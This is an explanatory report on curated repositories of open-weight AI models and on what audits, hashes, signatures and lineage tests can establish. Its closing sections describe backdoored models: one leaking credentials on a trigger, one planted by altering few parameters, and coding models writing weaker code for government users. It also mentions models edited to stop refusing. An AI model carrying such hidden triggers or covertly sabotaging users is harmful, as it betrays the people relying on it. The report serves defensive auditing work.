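# Curated repositories of open-weight AI models and what pre-release audits can establish

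## What are open-weight models, curated repositories and pre-release audits?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts until the model turns an input such as a question into a useful output. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all published open-weight models. Users commonly find them on open hubs, which are websites where anyone can upload a model, such as Hugging Face. In a curated repository, the operators admit only models that meet their stated criteria, for example on safety or documentation. An audit is a formal check of a model against such criteria.

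Open-weight models are no longer far behind the best commercial systems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, estimated the gap at less than a year, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at several months. Companies disagree about how to respond. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter asking policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Days later, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published a post disputing the idea that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

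A curated repository helps with a smaller problem than that dispute. Someone who has already decided to use an open-weight model must choose one file from a great many, and hubs host altered copies alongside the originals. When CBS News reported on the subject, Hugging Face listed more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", the usual label for a model edited to stop refusing requests.

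### What a downloader gets

With a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude, the company keeps the weights. A customer sends text and receives text, and the company can watch for misuse, change the model or close the account. With an open-weight model, the customer has a copy of the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that the weights capture what the model learned in training, so the customer can reuse and adapt the model without repeating that training. Without an account with the developer, the customer can run the model on a private or rented machine, study its internal workings, alter the weights and share the altered copy. The practical limit is hardware, which is a serious constraint for the largest models.

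Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to weights that anyone can download (Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 are their examples) and finally to weights, data and code together. A model is fully open if its developer releases the weights, the training code, and either the training data or the means to rebuild it. With only the weights, an auditor can test what a model does but cannot repeat the training from start to finish, so the developer's account of how it made the model is hard to confirm.

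The term "open source" doesn't reliably indicate what a developer has released or how it may be used. Journalists and companies often apply it to models that come with weights and little else, and specialists still disagree about which components it requires. Licences can also restrict the use of published weights. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026, but ilSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that the licence requires some companies that sell access to the model and exceed a revenue threshold to go through a security review by Z.ai.

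### How the same model comes to behave differently

People usually modify a downloaded model before using it. The deepest of the common changes is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on additional data and so alters its weights. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, or a university on a language with few speakers. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals, sometimes unintentionally.

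Quantisation changes the weights too, though only by rounding them. A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes), takes up about 140 gigabytes. At 4 bits per weight it takes up about 35, so it can run on much cheaper machines. The weights become less precise, because four bits can represent only sixteen values. If the values for one block of weights run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.137 in that block is rounded to 0.1. Most of the model's answers may change little, but the quantised copy is a different file, so a test of the original is only indirect evidence about the copy.

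A system prompt is a standing instruction that the operator places before every conversation, such as "answer only questions about city services". It does not change the model's weights. On a closed service, the company or its business customer writes the system prompt. Whoever runs a downloaded model writes its system prompt and can rewrite it at any time.

Other safeguards run outside the model, as separate programs that screen what users type or what the model produces and block what looks harmful. Developers of closed models rely heavily on these filters. A developer can publish them along with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe them as trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. A model's safe behavior on the developer's own website may therefore depend a good deal on filters that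 a downloader never runs.

A "deployed system" is a model together with its instructions, tools, filters, hosting software and users. Repositories usually list a model rather than the deployed system that the public uses.

### A help desk, and five words for checking a model

Suppose a public library of models is deciding whether to list a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model. A city wants to use the model for its help desk, where residents ask about rubbish collection, parking permits and housing benefit. The developer put the weights on an open hub eight months ago, with a model card, a document describing the model's purpose, training, test results and limits. The city can afford only one modest server, so it would run a 4-bit copy. It would add a system prompt, a tool that searches the city's web pages, and a filter for abusive messages.

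If the library's staff put 500 typical residents' questions to the model and count the correct answers, they have run an evaluation, which is a test or a set of tests. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "audit" for an assessment that an organisation carries out systematically, rather than one that individuals run ad hoc, and treats evaluations as the tests underneath it. Bengio and colleagues add that an audit reviews whether something complies with a standard, policy or procedure. An outside firm that compares the 500-question result, the model card and a check of the file with the library's published criteria is therefore carrying out an audit. This is an audit of the model, which Staufer and colleagues distinguish from an audit of the developer's governance and an audit of an application. The library is placed to offer a model audit, although the city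 would most like an audit of the application.

Certification is a formal statement that a named version of something meets a named standard, made by a body that takes responsibility for the statement. For example, a security institute might certify that version 1.2 of a model meets its rules for safe file formats. Hurried readers can mistake developers' own scores for certification. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, and ilSoftware.it reminded readers that the company's figures were not independent certification.

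Registration only requires the developer to enter the model's name, version and release date in an official register, and the entry may imply no judgement about quality. Curation is the library's own decision to admit the model and to keep it. The library can use an audit to make that decision, but it also considers taste and need. It might turn down a sound model because it already lists two that handle the city's languages better.

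### Three moments before "deployment"

Much of the literature calls an early check "pre-deployment", but the term has two meanings. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the period before a developer publishes the weights. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines deployment as putting a system into operational use and lists model release separately. Under that definition, the help-desk model is still "pre-deployment" for the city, although it has been public for eight months.

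A pre-release audit finishes before the model's weights are public, when the developer has the most options for responding to an adverse finding. The developer can retrain the model, release it first to a few vetted users, offer it only as a hosted service, or withhold it. Tse and colleagues sort models into zones along similar lines: full release if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously altered versions, restricted or staged release if the risk is tolerable only with precautions, and suspension if the model crosses a red line.

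Their example of staging is GLM-5.3. Z.ai wrote on the *GLM-5.3* model card that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". At the launch in mid-August 2026, the company said it would publish the weights two weeks later, after more safety evaluation, as TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported. Vetted security partners took part in that evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and the weights came out roughly on time. Z.ai staff co-wrote the framework that cites this release as an example, so the praise comes partly from the company itself. Because the company announced the date in advance and kept to it, the episode is better evidence that a developer can leave time to respond to a bad result than of how it would respond.

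In 2024, by contrast, Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours because they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. Android Authority reported that other people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again. If the researchers had run the test before publishing the model, they could have withheld it.

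A pre-listing audit finishes before a repository lists or hosts a model, but often after the weights have been public for months. If the library finds against the help-desk model, it can refuse to host or recommend it, but people can still download the copy on the open hub. Bengio and colleagues think that removal from a major platform puts a significant barrier in front of casual malicious users, but the library cannot remove the hub's copy. The effect of its refusal depends on how many people rely on its catalogue. For example, if city departments may choose only from the catalogue, a refusal keeps the model out of those departments and gives the developer a reason to fix whatever the auditors disliked. A developer might also agree to publish first through the library, in which case the pre-listing audit is also a pre-release audit and can have the same effect as one.

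The last moment comes before an organisation puts the model to use. The city can drop the plan, pay for a bigger server and a more precise copy, tighten the system prompt, or let the model handle parking while staff answer every question about benefits. Acting on a finding at this point can fully protect the city's residents from this use of the model, but it protects nobody elsewhere. The evidence is also better by now, because there is a whole system to examine, with its prompt, search tool and filter in place.

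### Four kinds of claim

If the library lists the model, it will be making claims about the model to the city, and what it takes to check those claims varies a good deal.

| Kind of claim | What the library might state | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The file | This copy is identical to the one the developer published. | The two files have different checksums (short codes that a program calculates from a file's contents). |
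| The documentation | The model card gives the sources of the training data, the languages and the licence. | The card lacks one of these. |
| The test results | In March the 16-bit version answered 460 of our 500 questions correctly. | The same test, under the same conditions, gives a clearly different count. |
| The behaviour in use | Residents who ask the help desk about housing benefit get correct answers. | Conversations from the live service contain wrong answers. |

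Anyone with both copies can check the claim about the file in minutes, but it can be true of a bad model as well as a good one. The claim about the documentation is modest, since a reader can confirm that the card has an entry on training data without knowing whether the entry is true. A claim that the card is accurate would be much stronger, and checking it would take evidence that may exist only inside the developer's company.

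The test measured one file on one set of questions, asked in one way. The city would run a different file, at 4 bits, with its own prompt. Its residents will write in languages and half-finished sentences that the 500 questions may not contain. So a model that scored 92% in March could do much worse at the help desk, or better if the search tool supplies facts that the model lacked. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

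The claim about behaviour in use is the one the city cares about, but the library is badly placed to make it because the city has not finished building the system and the conversations have not taken place. An entry reading "suitable for public help desks" would make this kind of claim, even if the only evidence for it were a matching checksum, a complete model card and a score of 460 out of 500.

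## Who has proposed curated repositories, and how would they work?

The idea of a public library of AI models comes from a wider campaign for "public AI", meaning models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) made the case for it in *An Alternative to Regulation*, when a few private firms ran almost all widely used AI systems. They thought public AI might be a state-backed chatbot service, a national agency, or "library-like organizations" that offer various models and help people use them.

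Vincent and colleagues did not work out how such a library would choose its models, but they noted that governments have long experience choosing vendors. They also noted that a public body may become liable for a service it offers in a way that a regulator does not. They thought a public service would have to compete with private ones on quality or become irrelevant. If a library offered a short list of thoroughly checked but outdated models, its users could easily go back to the open hub.

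### Audit access in exchange for public money

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue that published weights are of little use to people who lack the hardware and staff to run them. They want public institutions to host models as well as fund them, and they suggest three rules that would make those models easier to audit.

Under the first rule, a developer that takes public funding must give auditors access. A developer that wants a grant, or time on a public supercomputer, would agree to this before training starts, when it still needs the help. But private companies make most of the open-weight models people use. Tan and colleagues report that in January 2026 people downloaded Meta's Llama 3.1-8B from Hugging Face about 6 million times a month, compared with 170,000 times for OLMo 3-7B, a nonprofit's model. Meta doesn't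 need the grant, but a government might reach such companies by attaching the same condition to the AI services it buys, and Tan and colleagues do say that existing procurement money should serve the public better.

The second rule is to keep versioned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights at particular moments. Researchers who test a model through its developer's service often can't verify which version they are testing, or whether customers get the same one. Open weights reduce this problem because the tester has the file. But developers replace and delete files, and a public archive would let someone repeat a test on the same version years later.

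The third rule is that whoever runs the computers must be separate from the developer being evaluated. A developer that hosts its own evaluation can watch what the auditors ask or cut off their access. Tan and colleagues connect all three rules with AI Assurance Levels, a four-step scale for how much confidence an audit can support. They put most private audits at the lowest step.

### Two collections of "vetted" models

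Joshua Tan is also the contact for developers who want to offer a model through the Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit service much like the library described in the 2023 paper. The service runs models on donated computers, and visitors chat with them on a website. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) advertises "multiple vetted models", which were then Apertus from Switzerland and SEA-LION v4 from Singapore, and states that the organisation's model selection is fully open.

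Public AI's *Become a Model Partner* gives priority to partners that bring a model with a clear national or scientific identity, a launch tied to a news event, and government support. Interested developers contact Public AI by e-mail. Neither document lists any audit criteria, such as tests, minimum scores or required disclosures. "Vetted" seems to mean that the staff know and approve of the institution behind the model. This offers some assurance, since a national laboratory is unlikely to supply a maliciously altered file, but it is little evidence of how the model behaves.

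The Utility also adds national system prompts, reference collections and web search, so its visitors use a deployed system rather than a bare model. On the partner page, Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the Apertus project, says that a company's system for answering tax questions in Zurich "hallucinates very little". This is the impression of someone who helped make the model, and the page gives no count of right and wrong answers.

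CSCS, the Swiss national supercomputing centre, runs a similar service for research projects. Its *LLM Inference API Service* offers "Apertus and other vetted models". In late 2026 it listed nine: four versions of Apertus, two Qwen models from Alibaba, two GLM models from Z.ai and one Gemma model from Google. CSCS gives no vetting criteria in the guide either, and says it offers few models so that it can use its machines fully and keep costs down. It also advises users to audit the models' results themselves, because other organisations trained most of the models and built in their own biases and principles. CSCS recommends Apertus, which is fully open, but helped to develop it, so the recommendation is not the kind of independent judgement that Tan and colleagues' third rule is meant to protect.

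CSCS keeps better records than its use of "vetted" might suggest. It labels both Qwen entries FP8, meaning that these copies store weights in 8 bits. In a separate list, it gives the dates on which it withdrew five models: two older versions of Apertus on 21 October 2026, then GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super on 16 November. It doesn't give reasons. Newer versions have replaced the Apertus and GLM models, but CSCS lists no newer Kimi or Nemotron model, and a user can't tell whether it withdrew those two because of cost, low demand or a fault.

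With both collections, a user has no way to name a finding that would have kept a model out.

### Hubs, registers and other proposals

On an open hub, people upload models first and the operator reacts afterwards. Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malicious code and can remove material that breaks its rules, but it does not approve each model in advance, and could hardly do so. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from Qwen alone. Spending one hour on each would take an auditor more than 80 working years.

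Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face, The Next Web reported. Nvidia publishes its own open-weight models, so if Hugging Face began to recommend models, it would be judging its owner's products alongside competitors'.

In 2024, McKernon and colleagues proposed national registries of advanced AI models so that governments would know which models exist and have basic facts about them. A registry could help a library by establishing each model's exact name and version, but it wouldn't show who is running a downloaded copy. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. Tracking it would require a record of users, which would be far more intrusive than a record of models.

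Netan Mangal, an engineer who works on AI security, has proposed something much smaller, the Open Source Model Safety Index. On Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, he asks for $13,400 to extend the index from one model to more than twenty in three or four months. His timetable is more modest and promises 10 to 15. Each model would get a public "safety card" with scores on five matters:

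- whether users can talk the model out of its safeguards;
- what harmful abilities it has;
- whether instructions hidden in a text can hijack it;
- whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy;
- how safely it acts when it has tools.

Mangal worries that developers will train on the published questions, deliberately or not, and raise their scores without making their models safer. He would therefore keep some questions private and publish the difference between each model's public and private results. He also plans a small trial to measure how much safety models lose after fine-tuning. The index would not host models or refuse any, but a library could use its cards as evidence. The budget for twenty models is about $670 per model, which is low partly because Mangal would take no salary.

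The Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, proposes a bargain with the largest AI companies, which want an antitrust safe harbour. This legal protection would let competitors cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, any company that used it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. That evaluation would be a pre-release audit in the strict sense, unlike the checks at Public AI or CSCS.

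A fixed release schedule conflicts with the evaluation, however, because an evaluation is only useful if it can make a company miss its date. Businesses want fixed dates so that they can plan, and the evaluators would know that a bad result disappoints everyone who had planned around the release. The institute concedes that its proposal requires models that are strong enough to beat Chinese rivals, safe enough to publish and harmless to the companies' intellectual property, and that the range of such models may be narrow.

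### How a library would admit a model

None of these projects sets out a whole admission procedure, though most of the parts exist somewhere.

| Step | What the library does | Does anyone do this now? |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Takes a request to consider a named version | Yes. Public AI takes requests from developers by e-mail. |
| Identity check | Confirms who published the file and compares checksums | Partly. Hubs display checksums, but neither Public AI nor CSCS describes a comparison. |
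| Document review | Reads the licence and model card against a checklist | Partly. Researchers score developers' transparency, but neither collection states a minimum. |
| Tests | Tests the exact copy that it would list | Partly. Government evaluators and Mangal's index test models, but not in order to admit them. |
| Decision | Admits, admits with limits or refuses, and gives reasons | Partly. Public AI and CSCS choose models but publish no refusals. |
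| Published scope | States what it tested, when, and what it left out | Proposed, in the form of Mangal's safety cards. |
| Appeal | Hears a developer who disputes the decision | Neither collection describes one. |
| Removal | Withdraws the model, with a date and a reason | Partly. CSCS gives dates without reasons. |

The library lets prospective users nominate models, as well as developers. If only developers could nominate them, the library would miss many of the models people use, because a large company gains little from a small library's approval. A city that wants a 70-billion-parameter model for its help desk, for example, names the version, says that it will run a 4-bit copy, and describes the intended use.

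The identity check is easy for the original file but harder for the 4-bit copy on the open hub, because a stranger may have made that copy, in which case the developer has published no checksum for it. The library can instead download the original, check it, make its own 4-bit copy and publish that copy's checksum. It then knows the history of the file used in every later step.

Reading documents costs less than running a large model, so the library should review a model's documents before testing it. Sometimes the review is enough to decide. A licence with conditions like those of GLM-5.3 may rule the model out for one user and make no difference to another. If the licence suits the city, the library moves on to tests. It should write down the pass marks beforehand, because otherwise the staff will be tempted to lower them for a popular model.

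People other than the testers should decide whether the library admits a model, and they need more options than yes and no. They might admit it for general questions but not for advice on benefits, or ask the developer for missing evidence. They should also publish refusals, because otherwise nobody can tell a model that failed from one that nobody nominated. However, if a refusal rests on a security flaw that attackers could use, the library may have to withhold the details for a while.

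The city could see from the published scope which copy the library tested, on what date and in which languages, and that the library did not test the city's own search tool. A developer might then appeal, arguing that the testers set the model up wrongly, for instance by leaving out formatting it needs to answer well. Someone who took no part in the original decision should hear the appeal. A new model can stay off the list until the appeal is decided. If the library finds a dangerous fault in a model it already lists, it should withdraw the model before hearing any appeal.

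When CSCS withdraws a model, its users lose access because the model runs on CSCS's machines, but a city's downloaded copy keeps running after a download library withdraws the model. The library therefore needs to know who has downloaded the model and tell them why it was withdrawn. A city can safely keep a model that is merely out of date, but may need to switch off a faulty one the same day. CSCS already subscribes its users to notices of changes automatically, a sensible practice for download libraries to copy.

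### What governments do now

The US government's main programme for testing models before release reportedly excludes open-weight models. President Trump set up the voluntary reviews by executive order in June 2026, and officials explained the details to AI companies at a closed meeting on 4 August. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt, and Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that American ones would be too. China's state news agency Xinhua, citing American press reports, added in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the review covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that an exempt model might be reviewed later if its abilities jumped.

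These accounts come from unnamed sources. CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework as of 10 September, so outsiders could not check the accounts against the text.

There is a practical case for the exemption, although it seems backwards at first because nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. The programme is voluntary, and the US government has little influence over a developer in China. Once that developer publishes the weights, American officials can test the model without anyone's permission.

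The US government has been preparing to test newly released open-weight models. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked which companies could host such models for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced AI for national security risks. Hansen, writing for the news site MeriTalk, reports that NIST wanted hosts able to set up new models quickly, run them accurately and keep none of the test data. This would satisfy Tan and colleagues' third rule, since the developer would not run the machines. But testing would start after release, too late to prevent publication. A library could still use the results in its audit before listing a model, if the government published them in enough detail.

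Some open-weight developers have also promised audits of their own organisations. Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Google signed a White House accord in September 2026, along with Anthropic and SpaceX. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls during training and deployment, internal teams that check those controls, outside auditors, and a committee of the company's board. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. In December the companies agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to set minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. These auditors would check a company's controls rather than a particular model file, and a company's monitoring covers only the copies it runs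 itself.

Congress has so far sorted open-weight models mainly by nationality. A bill that passed a House subcommittee on 1 September 2026 would have the Commerce Department compare models from "foreign adversaries" with "qualified" American open models on cost, capability and performance. According to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026), a model qualifies if US persons developed it and made it available, and it doesn't have to pass a test. A carelessly built American model could therefore qualify, and a hurried reader could easily think "qualified" means the model is good.

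The government has also begun to exclude models by name. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that an order made public in October banned DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. The two House committees want to extend the ban to all models developed in China. With a ban, federal offices must still find out for themselves whether any permitted model is good enough. The committees also recommend a national open-weight initiative with public computing power and shared evaluation facilities, which is closer to what a library would need.

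The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose information about them. It waives some of these duties if the developer releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights and information about its architecture and use. The developer then need not prepare the technical file for regulators or the documentation for companies that build on the model, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must evaluate those models whether the weights are open or closed. A training-data summary should therefore be available to a European library for every general-purpose model on the EU market, but a smaller open model may have no detailed technical file.

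### Is a curated list worth having?

Commercial hosts already run open-weight models cheaply, and anyone can find the models on a hub, so a curated public repository may be unnecessary. Tan and colleagues reply that private access can disappear. They note that Meta can stop publishing models or tighten its licences, and that Alibaba withdrew the free version of its Qwen Code service in April 2026. This is a fair argument for public hosting but a weaker one for curation, because a downloaded file still works after the company stops offering the model.

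Mangal has a better argument for curation, which is that organisations adopting the same open-weight model repeat much the same safety tests, and most keep the results to themselves. Suppose 200 cities each spend two weeks on the basic checks, for a total of 400 weeks. A curated repository could save most of that work by spending ten weeks on a more careful version. The cities would still have to test their own prompts, tools and languages, so the saving depends on how much of their testing is the same. Nobody seems to have measured that.

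Another worry is that public bodies are slow. Tan and colleagues respond by citing public successes such as GPS and the Hubble telescope, and suggest that nonprofits could do the work with public money. But those projects had years to develop a single system, while a library must keep up with models that are constantly being replaced. Of the fourteen models on CSCS's current and withdrawn lists, five were withdrawn within a four-week period in the autumn of 2026. A three-month audit could finish after the model has been withdrawn. Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, exaggerated when he said that AI regulation in general would be obsolete within 48 hours, but a library would be wise to do its quick checks first and publish the results while the longer checks continue.

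Public bodies can also fall under the influence of those they judge. Tan and colleagues think good design can prevent this, citing CERN, the physics laboratory, and W3C, the web standards body. A library of national models faces this problem too. Public AI hopes governments will fund it long term, and it favours models with government support. If a ministry pays for both a model and part of the library, the staff will find that model very hard to reject. It would help to publish the pass marks and to use outside testers whose pay does not depend on the result.

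A list could entrench large developers. Baker Botts reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that work as a "moat" against competitors. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* objects more broadly to government favouring one kind of AI over another. Large developers would have an advantage if each developer had to pay for its own audit, because a university group can't match Meta's budget. If the library pays, a list might help small developers, whose models now compete for attention with Llama's millions of downloads, because a good audit would give users a reason to look at them.

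A curated repository's effects also depend on whether anyone is required to use it. In December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). A voluntary catalogue does not restrict that access. If a government tells its departments to use only listed models, the catalogue protects more people, but a wrongful refusal then harms a developer far more, so the repository needs a rigorous appeals process.

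Strict admission rules can also hurt users. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked its staff from getting help with their analysis. The Manhattan Institute recounts that they finished the work with GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own servers. A library that refused every model with strong hacking skills would have excluded the model these defenders used. Both defenders and attackers could still have downloaded it from the open hub, so refusing it would have little effect on either group unless the library were the main source.

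The hardest objection to answer is that a listing may create false confidence and persuade people to stop checking. The House committees found that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2026 test by the consulting firm Booz Allen, in which three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. An auditor who never mentioned the user's employer would have missed this, and the library would have listed the models.

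Defenders of curation can reply that people choose models anyway, and that without a list they rely on download counts, developers' own scores or a colleague's advice, which are even less likely to reveal such behaviour. They can also promise to publish what each audit left out. These answers are convincing for a buyer who reads the whole entry, but much less so for a busy official who checks only that the model is in the catalogue. A library for the general public is likely to have many readers like that official.

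## What can an audit establish about a model's origin and documentation?

Before asking the help-desk model any questions, the library's staff can check whether they have the file that the developer published. They can usually be nearly certain of the answer, which is rare in an audit. It is much harder to learn what the developer did to the model before publishing it, and for that the staff depend heavily on what the developer chose to write down.

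### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a checksum calculated from a file's contents, and with the common SHA-256 method it is 64 characters long. Changing one weight out of 70 billion produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. The library calculates the hash of its own download and compares it with the one the developer published. If the hashes match, the library has the same file that the developer hashed.

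The comparison is only as reliable as the published hash. If an intruder gets into the developer's account on the hub and swaps the file, the hub will calculate and display a hash for the new file, and the library's comparison will still find a match. So the library should take the hash from somewhere else, such as the developer's own website or a record the library's staff made months earlier. It should also hash every file in the download. Weights come with several smaller files, including one that sets out how to format a conversation before the model reads it, and editing that file alone could change the model's answers.

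A digital signature lets users detect a swapped file. The developer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. The developer's software calculates the file's hash and signs it with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. An intruder who swaps the file can display a new hash but can't sign the new file without the private key. NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI / Cybersecurity* states that the company signs each model in its NIM line, which packages models for businesses, so that customers can detect unauthorised changes.

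A valid signature shows that someone holding a particular key signed exactly this file. The library must still establish that the key belongs to the developer, and it can't tell from the signature whether someone stole the key. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes this limit in a system that keeps weights encrypted until a customer's hardware passes a check. If an attacker has already extracted a key from the hardware, signatures made with it look the same as legitimate ones. A valid signature also doesn't show that a model is good, since a developer can sign one that gives terrible advice about housing benefit.

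The original's hash won't match the city's 4-bit copy. If the library makes that copy itself, it can sign it and publish the original's hash, the rounding program and the settings. Someone else can then repeat the conversion and get the same file, as long as the program always gives the same output for the same input. A stranger's copy is harder to check, but the library can still compare its weights with the original's. With simple rounding, each weight should be within half a step of the original, which is 0.05 in the earlier example with steps of 0.1. Larger differences would need explaining, though some legitimate methods can produce them by rounding in more complicated ways. Even if all the differences are small, the stranger may not have rounded honestly, since someone could deliberately choose values within that tolerance.

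### Malware scans and lineage tests

A malware scan looks for harmful code in the download. Developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a format that can run arbitrary code on the user's computer when a program loads the file. Attackers have hidden malicious programs in such files, and researchers at the security firm F5 warn against treating a hub's scan as a guarantee, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. A clean result means only that the scanner recognised nothing harmful. The library can avoid most of the problem by accepting only formats that store numbers without instructions, such as Safetensors.

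Even a perfect malware scan would not test how the model behaves. If someone has trained a model to write insecure code, that tendency is spread across the weights, where a malware scanner would not detect it.

A lineage test checks whether one model descends from another. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, sometimes in several countries. This gives more people a chance to introduce a harmful behaviour and makes it harder to work out who is responsible. Ancestry can also matter legally. For example, a federal office barred from using DeepSeek would want to know whether a model with a different name is DeepSeek with some extra training.

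If both models' weights are public, a tester can compare them directly by calculating the cosine similarity between corresponding weights, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Training normally starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with largely unrelated weights, even if they have the same design. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. For two random lists of a million numbers, the typical size of the cosine is about 0.001 (one divided by the square root of a million), so a value of 0.98 would be practically impossible by chance. Real weights aren't purely random, so a careful tester would also measure some pairs of models known to be unrelated. Someone can disguise a copy by rearranging its internal parts without changing what it does, so a good test has to allow for this.

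A match is strong evidence of common ancestry, but the tester may not know which model came first or what the later developer changed. The absence of a match is weaker evidence of independence, because a developer can train a new model on an older model's answers (distillation), and the new model may pick up the older one's habits without containing any of its weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of undisclosed influence a "hidden heritage problem". Users can't tell, for example, whether a model's way of refusing requests came from its developer or from another company's system. Similar answers from the two models may raise a suspicion of distillation, but similar training data could also produce them.

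### Why Microsoft and NVIDIA put provenance first

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*, a guide for organisations that run these models on their own machines. Scovetta (2026) announced it for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes it as a taxonomy of risks with evaluations to measure them. The taxonomy has 30 types of risk in five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction, and bias.

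The guide advises organisations to "establish provenance before behavior", Help Net Security reports. They should first use cryptographic signing to confirm that they have the file the developer published, and only then test what the model does. The two companies argue that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." If a model has no signature, they advise recording its integrity as an open risk, which is less strict than rejecting the model.

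This order seems right, and not only because of cost. The guide warns that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without changing its performance on ordinary tasks. An altered copy of the help-desk model might therefore still answer 460 of the library's 500 questions correctly, and the staff would reasonably conclude that it was unaltered. Comparing hashes would reveal even the smallest alteration in minutes. In a recent controlled experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe changed about 0.02% of a model's parameters to plant a lasting backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret signal. A behavioural test can easily miss a change of that size, but the altered file has a different hash.

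Provenance is much less help if the buyer's doubts are about the original developer. F5's researchers complain that most developers of open-weight models don't disclose their training data, and that buyers have no guarantee about how the training was done. A signature from such a developer confirms where the file came from, but the buyer still can't inspect the developer's work. Microsoft and NVIDIA both publish models, and NVIDIA already signs its NIM models, so the advice also suits NVIDIA's products. But other developers could easily sign their models too.

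The companies have since worked on assessing model behaviour. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench on 1 December. NVIDIA developed this set of tools with Microsoft and other partners to evaluate and reduce the risks in the shared taxonomy. One partner is Hugging Face, which could in principle show provenance records and test results on the same web page.

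### Hidden triggers

A backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears, such as an odd phrase or a particular kind of user. Ordinary testing is a poor way to find backdoors. If the trigger were a random string of ten letters and digits, there would be about 3.7 quadrillion possibilities, and a million random guesses would have roughly a one in 3.7 billion chance of including it. Testers could find a trigger such as "the user works for the government" much more easily, but only if they thought to try it.

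ProjectDiscovery, a security company, showed that this is a practical concern by using modest resources to hide a backdoor in a small Qwen model. When the altered model ran inside a coding tool and met its trigger, it leaked the project's credentials. The researchers wrote that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a model, referring to the security tools that companies normally use. ProjectDiscovery sells security software, but the claim is fair for tools designed to find malicious programs rather than malicious weights.

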